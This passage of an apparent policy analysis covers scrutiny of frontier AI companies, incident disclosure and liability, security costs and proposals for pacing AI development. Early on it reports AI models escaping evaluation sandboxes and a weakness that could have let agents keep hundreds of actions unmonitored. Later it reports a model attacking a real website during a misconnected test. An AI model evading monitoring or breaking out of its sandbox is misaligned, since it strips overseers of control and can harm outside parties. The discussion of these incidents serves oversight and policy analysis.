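With these invented figures, the reviewers restore most of the lost scrutiny and add one percentage point of risk. The calculation assumes that people notice faults independently. In practice, colleagues with the same training and the same manager tend to miss the same things, so reviewers from outside the project or the company may help more than the table indicates.

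Limited inside access can let outside reviewers find a problem at an AI company without letting them confirm that the company has fixed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

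When Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside evaluators in summer 2026, it also cut off scrutiny of its unreleased models soon after some of its models had misbehaved. It had good reason to pause the tests, because the breaches had happened in a test environment run by an outside company. Anthropic let the tests resume once it had asked evaluators to accept new rules. Sandboxes must have no internet access by default. Before a test, evaluators must have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. During the test, a monitor must watch the model's reasoning and actions, and end the run if the model goes beyond its task. These precautions are sensible, but a small evaluator may struggle to afford them.

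Secrecy can also hide disagreement. A manager who controls the list of authorised staff can leave out a colleague who keeps objecting and cite security as the reason. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 raised a similar suspicion. A company could reduce such suspicion by having its internal auditors review every decision to remove someone's access.

Limiting what people can copy usually hinders scrutiny less than limiting what they can see. Researchers can study a model's behaviour, and evaluators can read its transcripts, without being able to download the weights. Limits on copying do not protect research secrets, though, because people can memorise them.

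### Candour and liability

When one company admits a failure, others often benefit. Anthropic searched its records in July because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, and it found three breaches it had not previously reported. Without OpenAI's admission, Anthropic might have kept testing models in the same faulty environment.

Smaller admissions can help too. Irregular, the security-testing contractor, told OpenAI on 29 July about a hacking exercise whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The exercise was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model attacked the real site. Anyone who reads OpenAI's account can check their own tests for the same coincidence.

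A company that reports its own incidents takes on legal risk by doing so. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that OpenAI reported itself. A rival that never searched its records for incidents would have given the state much less evidence.

In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident might cost a company $10 million in legal bills and lost business. If the company kept quiet, there might be a 20% chance that the incident would come out anyway and cost it $20 million. Silence would then cost $4 million on average, so a company that considered only money would not report. A $1 million fine for failing to report, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a single violation, would raise that average only to $4.2 million.

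A legislator could try to change that decision by:

- raising the fine above $30 million
- protecting companies that report promptly, so that reporting costs less than silence
- giving outside evaluators enough access to raise the chance of discovery to 50%, at which point silence would cost $10.5 million even with the existing fine

Aviation's no-fault system is based on protecting people who report incidents, but that protection can't simply be extended to every incident at an AI company, because a company that harmed somebody should not escape liability by reporting it first. A narrower rule could stop the state from using a promptly filed report as evidence but let it prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This rule would suit near misses best, since nobody has been harmed and the report is useful mainly for what others can learn from it.

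Securities law has already influenced what Anthropic discloses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company revealed its delay to pretraining on 26 October, in the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. The document listed the delay among the risks to investors, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The article is scornful of Anthropic's motives but accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

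It is too early to say whether California's lawsuit has made OpenAI less open. The company was still disclosing weaknesses in its systems in October, after the state had subpoenaed it. Two days after the state sued, OpenAI published a document that mentioned its training pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but those decisions reflect fairly well on the company, so mentioning them is weak evidence of openness. If liability does discourage candour, the effect will be hard to see, because it will consist of searches for weaknesses that nobody orders and reports that lawyers make vaguer.

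### Restraint and competition

A company may not have enough reason to pay for security, even though it can lose its lead over competitors through theft. A hypothetical calculation shows why.

A company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Each year, there is a 20% chance of a theft that wipes out the lead, so the company loses 0.8 months a year to theft on average. A new security measure would halve that chance and save 0.4 months a year. But it would also slow research by 10%, so the company would lose 1.2 months a year if the rival continued at full speed, leaving it 0.8 months worse off overall. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the measure is worthwhile if it slows research by less than about 3.3%.

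Stronger protection can look even worse. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that resisting the most capable states would take a third of a company's budget. If it also slowed research by a third, the company would give up four months a year, its entire lead, to avoid an average loss of at most 0.8 months. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which a company that does the right thing falls behind while others remain insecure.

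This calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do to people outside the company. The measure leaves the company 0.8 months worse off and cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points, so it benefits society overall if a theft would harm other people by more than the equivalent of eight months of the company's lead. That threshold is easy to meet if a thief could use the model for a major attack, but hard to meet if the model can do little that public models cannot.

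Now suppose every rival has to adopt the same measure. They all slow down by 10%, so none of them falls behind the others, and the company keeps the 0.4 months it saves by preventing theft. The measure is then worthwhile for all of them, even though it wasn't for one company acting alone, but the public waits longer for whatever benefits their models bring.

Leads are short enough for safety delays to matter. Amodei, quoted by Ortutay, says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and Chinese models are seldom more than six to 12 months behind them. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of its lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

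Investors did not seem alarmed by the latest delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. But index funds had to buy the shares at the close of trading that day, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise, if any, was a response to the announcement. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since October.

### Proposals for joint pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of AI, which means slowing progress enough for safety measures to keep up. Anthropic later distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from a shared mechanism for the whole field, which it said must be "lawful, verifiable, effective". Such a mechanism could be hard to make lawful because competition law generally restricts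 agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

Proposals for common rules range from modest to far-reaching:

- Rep. Ted Lieu's office has promoted the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models.
- Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, with an exemption for work on alignment, security and safety.
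- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Without an agreed way to measure this, such limits would be hard to enforce.
- Under a conditional pause, described by Fudan University, leading companies in several countries would all stop together, but only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several criticisms of the July letter, including that the companies are asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The lead-time calculation explains why a company might sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to act alone. It does less to justify doing nothing, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped some of their work without such a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote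 that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable for audits and paperwork, which cost a small company almost as much as a large one. It applies less to a compulsory wait before using a new model for research. That wait would set back the companies with the most capable models most, because they gain the most from using those models to build new ones.

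A rule that applies only in the United States would not slow Chinese companies. A 90-day wait is half of a six-month lead, and the delays could add up if American companies had to wait after every new model. Each wait would set them back by less than 90 days, though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Theft of a model's weights could erase the whole lead at once. If companies used the extra time to protect their weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, slowing down might preserve more of the American lead than it lost. That depends on how likely a theft is, which nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies is in a good position to estimate.

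In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals a reason to copy them. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has and still set one.

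Verification is the hardest practical problem. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run, and the company will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Its 14-day wait is even harder to check, because the company also decides which work counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator with access to training records could confirm when a run started, but would find it harder to tell whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable, since the same experiment can do both.
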